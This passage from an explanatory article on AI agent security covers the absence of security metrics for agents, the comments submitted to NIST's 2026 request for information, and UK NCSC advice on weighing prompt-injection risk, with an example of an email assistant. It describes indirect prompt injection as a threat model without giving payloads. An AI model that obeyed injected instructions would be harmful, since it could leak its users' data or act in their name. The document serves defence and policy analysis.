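There is also no accepted way to tell how secure an agent is. Anthropic told NIST that agent security is improving but that nobody agrees on how to measure the improvement. As a result, it said, companies in regulated industries can't make informed decisions about which risks to accept. It added that there is no shared baseline for "secure enough" when an agent has access to a user's accounts and data. The Frontier Model Forum asked for repeatable ways to measure resistance to injection. Both would benefit commercially if customers thought such measures already existed, so their admissions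 are more credible than a security vendor's warning.

The small number of serious incidents so far doesn't show that AI systems are secure. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents, and it expected this to change. Rehberger worries that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security and then relax their precautions, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. Willison predicted a similar disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and in May he wrote that it had not happened yet.

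Still, the premise goes too far if it means that developers can't be confident of anything. Li and colleagues rate the available practices by maturity and put deterministic controls, such as lists of permitted tools, at the top. A developer can be confident that an assistant without a tool for sending email will not use one, though it may leak data some other way. There is less reason for confidence about how an assistant will use the tools it has.

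Anthropic regards not knowing how to build secure AI systems as a normal stage for a new technology, noting that people took years to learn not to put credit card numbers in emails. The history of SQL injection supports the view that the problem may be temporary, since developers learned to prevent such attacks with parameterised queries, but nothing similar exists for a model that reads untrusted text.

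### What organisations told NIST

In January 2026, NIST used its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* to ask how to secure agents against hostile input, compromised models and models that do harm without any attacker. It said these problems were already hindering adoption. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the March deadline. The Technology Policy Institute counted over 80 substantive comments among the replies.

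Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create new ones. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this position. Many commenters also named indirect prompt injection as the main threat and said that defences inside the model were not enough. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and others asked for at least one deterministic layer outside the model.

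NIST published its summary of the comments, AI 800-5, in May. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established security principles still apply but "will require adaptation".

Someone who thinks that developers simply need to apply known methods could cite the first half of that finding, and a sceptic could cite the second, but it doesn't settle the matter. A principle is much less specific than a method. Li and colleagues trace least privilege and several other principles to a paper that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, so these principles were available throughout the period when SQL injection was causing damage. Limiting what a compromised program could reach was good advice, but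 developers could prevent SQL injection only once they had a specific technique for it. For agents, the adaptation that the comments call for may be a modest extension of current practice or a research problem that takes decades.

The request to extend existing frameworks is weak evidence too, because it is mostly about where guidance should go. NIST could add a control for agents to its SP 800-53 catalogue even if nobody knew how to make it effective. Many of the companies also have practical reasons to prefer the frameworks they already follow. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued against rigid rules on the grounds that the field is in its infancy. A sceptic could use the same description to support advice to wait.

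The comments count against both extreme positions, that nothing from older security practice works and that established methods are sufficient. Many organisations that run agents recommend sandboxes, narrow permissions and monitoring, but they also ask for new methods. The think tank CNAS made both points in one passage, writing that many of the questions "are not new" and that the field "lacks mature frameworks" for handling agents that choose their own actions.

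### When a language model is the wrong choice

Companies have to decide what to deploy before anyone settles this argument. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises them to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product will remove, and to be wary of any vendor that claims to stop it. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

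He suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the email assistant, that means imagining a stranger who can read the employee's inbox, search the company's files and send messages in the employee's name. The company can rely on any limits that ordinary code places on those tools, because they would also bind the stranger, but it should not rely on the model's good judgement.

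The company also needs to estimate how often an attack might succeed, which remains uncertain even after very good test results. If it received 2,000 injected emails a year, it could not rule out a better-than-even chance that at least one would work, even given the 6,000 failed attempts on Irarrázaval's assistant. The true chance could be far lower, or higher against a skilled attacker. A company might accept that uncertainty if the worst outcome were a stranger learning a delivery date, but it would be reckless to accept it for merger documents.

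Often the company can remove the intolerable part and keep the rest. It could exclude the legal department's files from the assistant's search, or let the assistant draft messages that only an employee can send. This isn't possible when the intolerable part is the system's whole purpose. If an agent were built only to operate the valves in a water plant in response to incoming messages, the Centre's advice would be to consider building it without a language model. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that are between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, according to the Technology Policy Institute.
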